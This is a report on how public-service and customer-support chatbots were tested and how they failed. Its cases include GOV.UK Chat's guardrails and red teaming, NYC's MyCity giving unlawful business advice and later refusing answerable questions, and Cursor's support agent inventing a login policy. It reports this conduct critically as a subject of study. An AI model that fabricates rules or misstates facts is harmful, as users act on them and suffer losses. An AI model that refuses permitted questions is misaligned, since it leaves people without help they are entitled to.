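In 2023 the chatbot combined retrieval with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes five phases of testing, each lasting a couple of weeks. Only civil servants took part in the first three. Experts graded the answers and the retrieved pages. A red team of colleagues from across government tried to break the system and found some weaknesses, which the developers then guarded against. A dozen users joined in the fourth phase, and the agency invited 1,000 for the fifth.

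In a follow-up survey with 157 responses, nearly 70% of respondents found the answers useful and just under 65% said they were satisfied. The experts, however, judged the accuracy too low for a government site and found a few fabricated answers, mostly to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. User satisfaction is a weak guide to accuracy because someone who asks about a tax rule usually can't tell whether the answer is right.

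The chatbot sometimes failed because the system retrieved whole pages, and some were too long for the model. The developers later split pages into sections. A harder problem was that some users dismissed the warnings about errors because they trusted GOV.UK.

More red teaming in 2024 exposed several problems that the developers did not believe they could fix with prompt engineering, according to the Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024), a design record from that July. The developers decided to add a guardrail that checks the finished answer. Using a separate model call for each rule would have been more transparent and flexible than using one call for all the rules, but also slower and more expensive.

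### Two public pilots

The first public pilot began in November 2024, with links on selected business pages and a waiting list. The chatbot now ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) explains that specialists at HMRC, the UK tax authority, had scored the chatbot's answers during development and the team also compared them with examples by the agency's writers.

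The team had also rewritten the warnings, because neither a short notice on the start page nor a separate page before the chat had worked. The new version showed timed messages inside the chat and asked users to click "I understand" or "tell me more". The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that just under 80% of research participants then understood that answers could be wrong. That was much better than before, although the earlier tests had worded the question differently. Some users had believed that only their own badly worded questions could cause errors, or that they would spot any error themselves.

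This pilot drew 10,136 users and 23,838 questions. The chatbot's main failure was not answering some reasonable questions because of how people had phrased them. The developers responded by letting it ask a clarifying question. Some people also wanted an adviser who could see their records, which the chatbot still cannot offer.

A second pilot followed in the GOV.UK app in October 2025, this time with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Over four weeks, 641 people asked 2,670 questions. Together, the two pilots therefore had 10,777 users and 26,508 questions, which matches the rounded totals in the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

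The agency decided in December 2025 to release the chatbot. It made the chatbot available to app users on 26 March 2026 without publicity, watched how people used it, and announced it seven weeks later. During the early experiments, an official had said that such a service would need very high accuracy before unmoderated public use, according to UKAuthority's *GDS works on generative AI bot for GOV.UK*. But the agency's announcements do not include a minimum score for the chatbot. The bank agent that T-Tech tested, by contrast, had a fixed limit of 5% for critical errors.

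### How the current version answers

In this invented example, a user asks, "Can I get help with childcare?" The steps below follow the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and *DSIT*, an official transparency record for the second pilot.

1. Ordinary software looks for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user why.
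2. A guardrail blocks inappropriate questions, and a language model routes the rest. It distinguishes greetings, requests for advice and questions that guidance can answer. If the question is too vague, the chatbot can ask what kind of help the user means.
3. A semantic search compares the question with about 700,000 passages from roughly 100,000 pages.
4. A re-ranking step reorders the results. Specialists in the site's content helped to set weights for each type of document, so that current and relevant guidance comes first.
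5. Claude writes an answer, with instructions to use only those passages and to cite them. If they cover only part of the question, it gives a partial answer and points to the closest guidance.
6. Another model call checks the draft. The user sees it only if it passes, together with "Check this answer" links to the pages behind it.

Each passage keeps the headings above it, so a rule is less likely to lose its context. When a department publishes or changes a page, the website also sends it to the search index, which keeps the index up to date.

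Previous messages can still make the chatbot's answers less accurate, because it uses them to interpret new questions. The Government Digital Service's *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) advises people to clear the conversation before changing the subject, and says this makes answers more accurate.

The final guardrail mainly concerns what the chatbot may talk about. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* gives personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples of what it should catch, and the transparency record adds tone and quality. Neither document mentions checking each claim against the retrieved passages, as DoorDash's guardrail does for drafts that fail its first test. The developers measure groundedness when they test a new version, but an unsupported sentence in a live answer might still get through.

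All this takes an average of 10.7 seconds per answer. The agency chose accuracy over speed, and wrote in March 2026 that the latest models were more capable but slower than earlier ones. It tested different speeds and response modes with 144 people, who were more satisfied with faster answers. Showing the first words while the model is still generating the rest would shorten the wait, but the final guardrail would then have to check unfinished text. The developers expect that redesign to take substantial work.

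### What 90% accuracy means

The agency evaluates the chatbot in three ways. Automated tests run each new version on fixed questions with ideal answers, and a model scores the results. Subject experts and content designers review real conversations by hand, while red teams, including one from the government's AI Security Institute, look for weaknesses. After release, live monitoring flags possible problems for staff to examine.

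The developers score six qualities: groundedness, relevance (including how often the chatbot answers), factual accuracy, completeness, reliability and reputational safety. A change should improve at least one of them without harming the others. For facts, the automated tests use two measures, which in their usual form are

precision = correct facts in the answer / all facts in the answer

recall = expected facts that the answer includes / all expected facts

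If the ideal answer about childcare contains five facts and the chatbot gives four of them correctly, its precision is 100% and its recall is 80%. The recall is the same whether the missing fact is a phone number or the income limit, although only leaving out the income limit could cause a family to lose its support.

The published accuracy figure is based on a stricter test, in which assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. The agency explains that an "inaccurate" answer often covers some parts of the question and misses others, so the 10% is not a fabrication rate.

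Experts and automated tools shared the grading, but the agency does not say how much each did or which sample produced the 90%. In the web pilot, staff scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers, and in the app pilot the team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope. If the figure came from a random sample of 1,338, sampling error would give a range of about 88% to 92%. The choice of grader could affect the result more, as it did with T-Tech's four model judges.

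The chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure covers only questions that it answered, then out of 1,000 such questions:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 792 |
| Inaccurate or incomplete answer | 88 |
| No answer | 120 |

About 79% of people with a suitable question would then get an accurate answer. Another 12% would have to look elsewhere, which is inconvenient but much safer than acting on a wrong answer.

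### Better models or better engineering

As accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, the share of inaccurate answers fell by more than half. The Government Digital Service credits both its data scientists and advances in the underlying models, but does not say how much each contributed. It also does not say which model or questions produced the 76% figure, its earliest benchmark.

The two causes are hard to separate because the developers changed both at once. Between 2023 and 2025 they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and then to Claude Sonnet 4. They also split pages into sections, added re-ranking and routing, and rewrote the instructions. They say the work on instructions and structured input significantly improved accuracy, but again they give no figure.

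They could still find out by running the old pipeline with the new model, and the new pipeline with the old model, on the same questions. If the old pipeline scored 86% with Claude, for example, the newer model alone would have been enough for ten of the 14 points. Other public bodies would find the results useful. If most of the gain came from the model, a small council could buy access to it, whereas re-ranking and expert review need staff.

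### The 508 blocked attacks

During the pilots, people made 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the chatbot, or trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful response. The agency says its guardrails stopped all of them. That is a good result for a government service that strangers will try to embarrass, but it doesn't show how accurately the chatbot answers ordinary questions.

The attacks test whether the chatbot refuses what it should, not whether its ordinary answers are right and complete. A chatbot could block all 508 attacks and still get every tax question wrong or refuse to answer anything. The attackers are also a small and unusual group. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) notes that a typical user is highly unlikely to see harmful output, because producing it takes deliberate effort.

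Even as a security result, 508 failed attacks are consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.6%, by the rule of three. That limit holds only if later attackers resemble those in the pilots.

The two subjects have nevertheless been mixed up in public. In February 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked how effective the chatbot was at providing accurate information. The minister's reply in March (Lloyd, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) gave no accuracy figure. Lloyd mentioned user testing and independent evaluation, then described guardrails and red teaming, and said that in the October pilot the system had stopped every attempt to get around its safeguards. The agency published the 90% figure a week later.

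### Answers that leave out the condition

Criticism began as soon as the chatbot launched. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) summarises a Times report in which the tax expert Dan Neidle said some of the chatbot's tax answers were misleading. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* describes one of the newspaper's examples, which was about childcare.

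The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports a separate test from May 2026. The group got a good answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return, but worse answers about a heating payment and a gifted house. The consumer organisation Which? asked about rental income.

| Question | What the chatbot replied | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Will I keep tax-free childcare if my income rises by £1,000 from £99,000? | Yes, no upper limit affects you at that level | Eligibility ends when expected "adjusted net income" exceeds £100,000 |
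| My pension is £33,000. Must I repay my heating payment? | No | The £35,000 limit applies to all taxable income, not just the pension |
| Is capital gains tax due if I give my sister a house? | No | The law generally treats a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due |
| How does tax on rent work? | The first £1,000 is tax-free, with the correct reporting limits and deadline | A landlord must choose between that allowance and actual expenses |

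The childcare answer's conclusion may have been right, because a £1,000 rise takes the income to exactly £100,000, which is not over the limit. But eligibility does not depend on salary alone, and a little income from another source would make the parent ineligible. A parent who had read that no limit applied would have no reason to check.

The answer about the heating payment suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right guidance, but it opened with a plain "No", and many people will stop reading there. It could have opened with "No, as long as your total taxable income is not over £35,000", which is only a few words longer. The answer about the house is worse than an omission, because the chatbot said outright that no tax was due when it may well be.

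A groundedness check would probably miss the omission in the rent answer, because the guidance supports what the answer includes. To find the omission, a checker would have to list the conditions in the retrieved passages and see whether the draft mentions each one that could change the outcome. Requiring every condition would make the answer as long as the guidance.

Adding more documents might not help either. The rent answer also failed to warn about Making Tax Digital, a new reporting system that became compulsory in April 2026 for landlords and self-employed people earning over £50,000. When Which? asked about that system by name, the chatbot explained the thresholds and dates in detail. So the search could find the information, but the question about rent did not retrieve it. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out that the chatbot does not use HMRC's technical manuals,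 so in other cases the detail may be unavailable to it.

A clarifying question such as "Do you have any income apart from your salary?" would suit the childcare case much better. The agency added such questions for ambiguous wording, but here the wording was clear and the chatbot lacked a fact about the person.

The ban on personal advice makes this harder, and the chatbot applies it unevenly. Which? asked several times how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate and got only refusals. In one case, the chatbot replied that the response did not meet the content guidelines, which suggests that the final guardrail had blocked a finished draft. A general explanation of the exemptions would have been useful and fairly safe. Yet the chatbot told the person with the £33,000 pension "No", although the answer depended on income it had no information about.

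The developers have ruled out fixes for single questions because the chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages. A fix has to be general, such as an instruction to state any income limit before saying that someone qualifies. Departments can also rewrite the guidance, and the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) tells them that the chatbot can only be as good as what they publish. If a page gives the £100,000 limit far from the main rule, moving the two together would also help people who read the page itself.

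Users bear most of the cost of an omission. Which? explains that they still owe the tax and may face a penalty. It adds that they are unlikely to avoid the penalty by blaming the chatbot, because the chatbot repeatedly tells them to check its answers.

### The government's reply and the results since launch

Before the launch, Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot had been "tested to essentially destruction" and was more accurate than people. The pilot results do not support the claim about accuracy, because they compare the chatbot with consumer AI assistants, not helpline staff. Public Sector Network adds that helpline staff can ask for more details or pass a call to a specialist, so comparing single answers would leave out part of what a helpline does. This is a fair point, but a helpline is also a poor standard for comparison if callers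 cannot get through.

The agency is more careful in its own statements, saying that the chatbot can make mistakes and that people should check the linked guidance. A reader can check a deadline against the linked page in seconds, but an omission is harder to catch because the reader has to search the page for a condition without knowing that it exists.

Few results are available since release. The Government Digital Service's launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), reports that more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions since March, with "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot. National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot* reports that accuracy matched the 90% from testing. Neither source gives the number of answers graded. The app had 563,000 registered users in May, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated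 into GOV.UK app* (2026), so only about 1.4% had tried the chatbot.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group found accuracy below 90%, but on a small sample of tax questions. Both findings can be right. If 30% of questions concerned tax and the chatbot got 80% of those right, it would need to get about 94% of the others right to reach 90% overall. Tax is among the topics people ask about most, so accuracy by topic would be much more useful to them than the average.

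Errors will affect more people as use grows. The government says some call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and the chatbot could handle up to half of routine enquiries. At 50,000 answers a day, an error rate of 10% would mean 5,000 inaccurate or incomplete answers daily. The accuracy score does not measure the consequences of errors, so it is unknown how many of these answers would lead someone to miss a payment or lose a benefit.

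### Eleven models on government questions

The Open Data Institute, a London research organisation, tested how language models answer questions about public services without GOV.UK Chat's pipeline. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 22,066 questions and expected answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. The researchers modelled the questions' style on posts from online forums such as Reddit and gave each imaginary asker an age, region and income. Seven models answered 7,355 of the questions, and the four from OpenAI's ChatGPT range answered 500.

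A small Llama model split each answer into claims and judged whether the expected answer supported them. The score combines two quantities:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

recall = supported claims / facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows five of the models, without example answers in the prompt.

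| Model | Mean score | Median score | Declined | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

ChatGPT 5.2 had a higher median score than Claude but a lower mean, because its typical answer was nearly perfect but enough answers were bad to pull the average down. All 11 models showed this pattern to some degree, and hardly any of them ever declined to answer. The refusal detector wrongly flags about 0.7% of valid answers, so only Kimi's refusal rate is clearly above the detector's false-positive rate.

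In one of the bad answers the Open Data Institute cites, Llama 3.1 8B said that adding a former partner's name to a birth certificate requires a court order, which could lead a parent to pay needless legal fees. In another, Qwen3-32B made the same kind of mistake found in the childcare answer when it gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking about its legal form, even though the deadline depends on it.

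Adding three example answers to the prompt made six of the models answer more briefly, and five of those six then scored lower. The institute takes this as a sign that models do not prioritise GOV.UK content when they have to be concise. The drops were small, between 0.006 and 0.045, so brevity seems to have little effect on scores.

The scoring can miss omissions because its recall counts supported claims, not the expected facts that the answer covers. Suppose the expected answer has four facts, one of them an income limit. A model makes ten claims, and eight of them restate the other three facts in different ways. Precision is 0.8, recall reaches its maximum of 1, and the score is 0.89, even though the answer omits the income limit.

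Claude's result suggests that something like this happened, or that the judge was lenient. If an expected answer contained ten facts, Claude's average score would mean that those ten facts supported about 21 of its 27 claims. Majithia and colleagues report that the judge agreed well with people and that overlapping claims were rare in the samples they checked. Both findings are hard to reconcile with these numbers.

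The Government Digital Service says that its chatbot scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but it does not publish the assistants' scores. The institute's test did not include GOV.UK Chat and the models it tested had no web search, so its results cannot confirm or refute the claim. A better comparison would put the same questions to GOV.UK Chat and to consumer assistants with web search switched on. Experts could then count missing limits and exceptions separately from false statements.

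## Errors found by the public: MyCity and Cursor

New York City opened its MyCity chatbot, built to explain government rules, to the public in October 2023. Five months later, reporters asked it ordinary questions about tips, cash and housing vouchers, and several of its answers would have led a business to break the law. In April 2025, customers of the programming tool Cursor found that its support agent had invented a login policy. The city and Cursor's developer have not publicly described most of the checks that answers went through before users read them, so some explanations of these failures are guesses.

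### A pilot with a promise of accuracy

The MyCity chatbot was for people who run or want to open a business. It used Microsoft's Azure AI services and, at first, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Mayor Eric Adams presented it on 16 October 2023 as a way to get answers from more than 2,000 city web pages. According to the NYC Mayor's Office *Transcript* (2023), Adams said the city was limiting the chatbot to information it knew to be right, so users would get "the accurate and correct information". Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, promised "no more Googling".

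Limiting the documents helps, but it did not stop the legal research tools from giving wrong answers.

The city gave visitors mixed signals about how far to trust the chatbot. Reuters' *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* (2024) reports that the city launched it as a pilot, and a small note on its page warned of occasional "incorrect, harmful or biased content". But the same page described the chatbot as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". It also suggested checking answers against the links provided, but many answers had none.

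### What the reporters asked

The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, published its tests on 29 March 2024. The reporters did not try to trick the chatbot. The examples below come from its article *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or their family lives |
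| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a law from 2020 |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Must employers tell staff about schedule changes? | No rule requires it | The city regulates this |
| Can a funeral home conceal its prices? | Yes | No, under a federal rule |

Rosalind Black, housing director at the charity Legal Services NYC, then tried the chatbot and found more errors. It replied that a landlord could lock out a tenant, which the city bans once the tenant has lived somewhere for 30 days. It also replied that a landlord could charge any rent, although the city has many rent-stabilised homes.

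The answers also varied. One reporter and Quartz each got the right answer about vouchers, but when ten of the reporter's colleagues asked the same question, all ten got the wrong one. If the ten replies were independent, an error rate below about 74% would have given less than a 5% chance of ten wrong answers (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a rate of 74%, asking the question three times before launch would have had a 98% chance of revealing the error.

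The chatbot kept giving wrong answers after the report. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) describes several from the following week, including one suggesting that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. The chatbot also said that a restaurant could serve cheese that rats had bitten, as long as it assessed the damage and told customers.

None of these tests gives an error rate, because reporters chose the questions and published the failures. The published examples show that the chatbot failed on several basic rules that the city itself enforces. Jonathan Soma, who teaches data journalism at Columbia University, told The Markup that it was "almost never right" (interview republished by Nieman Lab), but the examples do not support a claim that strong.

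### Which tests would have found the errors

The city had advertised the chatbot as a guide to complying with regulations and avoiding fines, so testers could have started with a list of the rules that most often lead to fines or complaints. Any such list would include the rules on vouchers, cash and tips. For each rule, testers could have written a question as a shop owner might ask it, had a specialist at the responsible agency write the correct answer, and asked the chatbot the question ten times. It would also have been worth repeating the test in other languages, where The Markup found similar errors.

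Some errors could not have shown up before launch because the rules changed afterwards. When Entrepreneur tested the chatbot in April 2024 (*New York's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong*, 2024), the chatbot gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour. The correct figure was $16, but $15 had been right until the end of 2023. The chatbot was also wrong about a rule on credit card surcharges that took effect in February 2024. To catch these errors, the city needed a permanent test set with an owner for each answer, and someone to update and rerun it whenever a law changed.

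A different design would have left fewer answers to test. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, examined 52 incidents, with MyCity as one of their main examples. One of their suggestions is to match high-stakes questions to replies approved in advance by people, and to leave only the rest to a language model. A city lawyer could write the answer about vouchers once, and every landlord whose question the software recognised would get the same text. The software could still fail to recognise a question with unusual wording. According to Offenhartz, Los Angeles went further and used chatbots with carefully selected content and no large language model.

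### What is known about the testing

Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, told a council hearing in September 2024 that the city had done "a substantial amount" of in-house testing before launch. Members of the public had also tried the chatbot so that the city could learn what they thought of its look and feel, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024). The public trial would measure satisfaction better than accuracy. In October, a council member asked another official, Alex Foard, what testing had preceded the launch. Foard did not know and offered to ask colleagues, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024).

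When city auditors asked again in 2025, they received a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary was too short to show whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

It would therefore be wrong to say that the city skipped accuracy testing. The testers may have left out these questions, or asked them once and happened to get the right answer. They may also have found the errors and failed to get them fixed.

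The technical cause is uncertain too. Soma built a similar chatbot from uploaded documents, asked it some of The Markup's questions and got accurate answers about the rules for landlords. Soma therefore suspected that the city had never loaded its documents properly. The search may also have missed the right page among 2,000, or the model may not have used it. Stanley and Lettie note that a search is less likely to find all the relevant documents as a collection grows. An engineer with a log of the retrieved passages could tell these explanations apart in minutes.

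### The city's defence

Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for the city's technology office, told Engadget that the site clearly marked the chatbot as a pilot, warned of potential risks and encouraged users to double-check the answers. Brown added that the chatbot had already given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers" (*NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out 'dangerously inaccurate' information*).

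Adams accepted that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, arguing that new technology has to be used in the real world to get its problems fixed. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this approach "reckless and irresponsible".

Fraser later told the council that staff had looked up every time someone had asked the questions in the news reports. Fraser said there were very few apart from the reported cases (citymeetings.nyc, *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot*, 2024). It is unclear whether Fraser meant that few people had asked those questions or that few had received wrong answers.

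The claim about thousands of accurate answers is quite likely true, but it doesn't include the number of wrong answers. It would also be true of a chatbot that gave 5,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones.

Adams's argument about real use has some merit, because developers cannot predict every way people will phrase a question. But developers could have thought to ask about tips without real users. A city can also collect real questions from a limited group first, as GOV.UK Chat did with its waiting list, although GOV.UK Chat and MyCity differ too much in model, date and subject for a direct comparison.

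### From wrong answers to refusals

The city upgraded the chatbot from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in the summer of 2024 and made it decline questions outside its subject. In March 2025 it added material from 311, the city's general information service. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) reports that in auditors' tests later that year, the chatbot often declined questions it should have answered.

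When the auditors asked whether a restaurant could put its rubbish five feet from the property line, the chatbot replied that it had no information. They asked again and got a detailed answer. It gave no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but answered well when they moved the word "kid" to the end. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors warn that these inconsistencies may particularly affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language. The technology office reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found 23 about government services that it had left unanswered.

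The technology office disagreed with the auditors. In its reply, which the New York City Comptroller (2025) published with the audit, it said that the chatbot was 95–99% accurate and almost never hallucinated, and that the office already reviewed answers weekly and did red teaming. The auditors responded that the office had divided by the number of prompts recorded instead of the number of questions asked. As a share of questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, the system records 900 and 860 of the answers are accurate. Accuracy is then 96% of recorded prompts but only 86% of questions. The lower figure would understate accuracy if the unrecorded prompts were mostly spam.

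The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from user ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and left 70 ratings, of which 50 were negative. The auditors reported that 71% of the raters were dissatisfied. The office reported negative feedback on about 2.25% of all responses, which is close to 50 divided by 2,200. Neither percentage is an error rate, because about 97% of the questions received no rating and people who get a bad answer may be more likely to rate it.

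Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor on 1 January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" at a press conference on 28 January, as Vice (2026) reports. A member of his transition team had read the reporters' findings and suggested closing the chatbot to save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February the city had taken it down.

### The login policy that Cursor never had

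Cursor is an AI tool for writing software, made by Anysphere. In April 2025, some customers found that switching to another computer logged them out. One wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam", an AI agent, citing a policy that did not exist. The email said Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", as eWeek quotes it.

The customer posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News, two sites popular with programmers, and the story spread quickly. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, replied on Reddit, "We have no such policy." He apologised and said a recent change to improve security might have caused the logouts. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register's report, adds that the cause appeared to be a race condition, a fault that depends on which of several operations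 finishes first. The company fixed the fault, refunded the customer and began labelling AI replies in email support.

The number of customers who left is unknown. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes a wave of cancellations, based on users' reports. eWeek mentions threats to cancel, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* states only that the incident "reportedly" led to cancellations. The company did not respond to Goldman's questions.

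Even less is public about the checks. Truell described AI replies as "the first filter for email support", which suggests that staff dealt with some messages later. In his statements, he did not say whether the agent searched company documents, another model checked its drafts or employees read a sample. There may have been a check even though a wrong answer got through, because no checker catches everything.

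A groundedness check would have had a good chance of stopping this email, because no genuine document could have supported the policy. A simpler rule might also have worked, such as holding back any reply that announces a restriction without quoting a source. But neither could have found the fault in the software. For that, the agent needed to pass the message to an employee, who might have noticed that several customers had the same new problem.

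### Whether a disclaimer changes what users do

After The Markup's report, New York replaced its small note with a more prominent one. In it, the city called the chatbot a beta product, told visitors to double-check its answers and warned against using them as legal or professional advice. By January 2026, visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it.

A disclaimer does not correct any answers, so it helps only if people check them and find the mistake:

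share of wrong answers still believed = 1 − (share of users who check × share of checks that reveal the error)

Suppose a warning leads 30% of users to check an answer, and checking a wrong answer reveals the error 80% of the time. Users then still miss 76% of wrong answers. Links make users more likely to check and more likely to find the error when they do, but many of MyCity's answers had no links.

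People may also trust the source more than the warning. Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, told Offenhartz that people give government "a different level of trust". GOV.UK Chat's developers faced the same problem. Most participants understood the redesigned warning, but people who know an answer may be wrong may still not check it.

The chatbot contradicted the new disclaimer. When a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it replied, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice," according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*. A model's replies depend only on its training and the text the software gives it, so a notice elsewhere on the page doesn't affect them. The city could have repeated the warning in the chatbot's instructions, which would probably have prevented this answer.

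The disclaimer also conflicts with the chatbot's purpose. The city had promised business owners that they would no longer have to search page after page, but an owner who follows the advice to double-check everything has to do that search anyway. Warnings make more sense for answers that people can verify quickly, such as a fee with a link to the official price list.

New York could have measured the effect by showing half of its visitors the old disclaimer and half the new one, then counting how many in each group opened an official page. At about 1,100 questions a month, two months of traffic would have been enough to detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share who did, if most questions came from different people. The city could also have run a smaller study, giving volunteers a wrong answer and recording how many would have acted on it. Without such results, it had no good reason to treat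 its disclaimer as protection against wrong answers.

Customers had complained that Cursor did not tell them "Sam" was an AI agent. The new label may make them more willing to question a surprising policy, but the company still has to stop the agent from inventing one.

### What the errors cost

| Kind of loss | MyCity | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to users and others | Unknown | Customers misled about a software fault |
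| Refunds and cancellations | Does not apply | One known refund, and an unknown number of cancellations |
| Staff time | Repairs and weekly reviews, hours unknown | Investigation and public replies, hours unknown |
| Public money | About $600,000 to build the foundations | None known |
| Trust | 50 of 70 ratings negative in summer 2025 | Public complaints, no measurement |

The most serious harm is also the hardest to count, because it can fall on people who never used the chatbot. The Markup could not establish whether anyone had acted on the false information, although one business owner had noticed errors and reported them to a restaurant trade group. If a landlord did turn away a family with a voucher because of the chatbot's answer, the family would have suffered most, and a feedback button would not have recorded it.

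citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024) reports that city employees maintained the chatbot and the city paid for software licences. Even an accurate chatbot would have needed some of this work, so the errors did not cause all of it.

Mamdani put the chatbot's cost at around half a million dollars, which is close to the reported cost of building it. The Markup could not find out what it cost to run, so the annual saving from shutting it down is unknown. Even a saving of half a million dollars would be only about 0.004% of the $12 billion budget gap that Mamdani was trying to close. The $100 million in the audit covers the whole MyCity programme, including a childcare portal that has handled more than 120,000 applications and renewals.

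If people had asked questions at the 2025 rate throughout the chatbot's 27 months, they would have asked about 30,000, and building the chatbot would have cost roughly $20 per question. This estimate is rough because use was probably uneven, but a city could compare a figure like this with the cost of a 311 call and the cost of having specialists check a few hundred answers before launch.

Lost trust is rarely given a monetary value, but Stanley and Lettie found one incident with a figure attached. Google's share price fell 8% after an advertisement for its Bard chatbot contained a false statement in February 2023. In March 2024, shortly before The Markup's report, Kim brought up Air Canada's chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about refunds, and told a panel that government must not lose trust in that way "even one time".

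Cursor's business did not suffer visibly. By the time of the incident, it had reached $100 million in annual revenue, and investors were reportedly discussing a valuation of nearly $10 billion. *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the company was worth $29 billion and an AI help desk handled 80% of its employees' support tickets. The error may still have cost it money. If 1,000 customers paying $20 a month had left, Cursor would have lost $240,000 a year, which is a lot for one invented policy but less than 0.3% of its annual revenue at the time.

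## How courts weigh a provider's safeguards

The Air Canada error had already led to a legal ruling a month before New York's small business commissioner cited it as a warning. Courts in the United States, China and Germany have since decided cases about false statements from chatbots and AI search. Of four of these rulings, providers lost two, in British Columbia (Air Canada) and Munich, and won two, in Georgia and Hangzhou. Safeguards and warnings helped the two winners because their liability depended on whether they had been careful. Air Canada gave no evidence that it had been careful, and such evidence would not have changed the outcome in Munich.

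### A refund rule that Air Canada did not have

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereavement travel. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which did not allow such requests after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within the 90 days and spent months asking for a partial refund without success.

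This may not have been a language model's hallucination. The chat took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the airline never explained how its chatbot worked. An employee may have written the reply in advance and got the rule wrong.

The decision, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), treats the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation. A customer then has to prove five things:

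1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement.
5. Relying on it caused a loss.

Safeguards matter for the third point. The company must take reasonable care to make its statements accurate and not misleading, but the law does not require every statement to be right.

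Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers called the argument "remarkable" and said the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page of its site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another.

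Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, but the decision gives little guidance on what would have been enough. Air Canada described no tests, reviews or checks. If it had shown that staff regularly tested the chatbot's answers on fares, it could have argued that this error occurred despite reasonable care. The only corrective step on record came after the complaint, when an employee admitted to "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot.

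The decision also leaves open whether contract terms could have protected the airline. The airline relied on its tariff, the document that sets out its conditions, but did not submit the relevant part.

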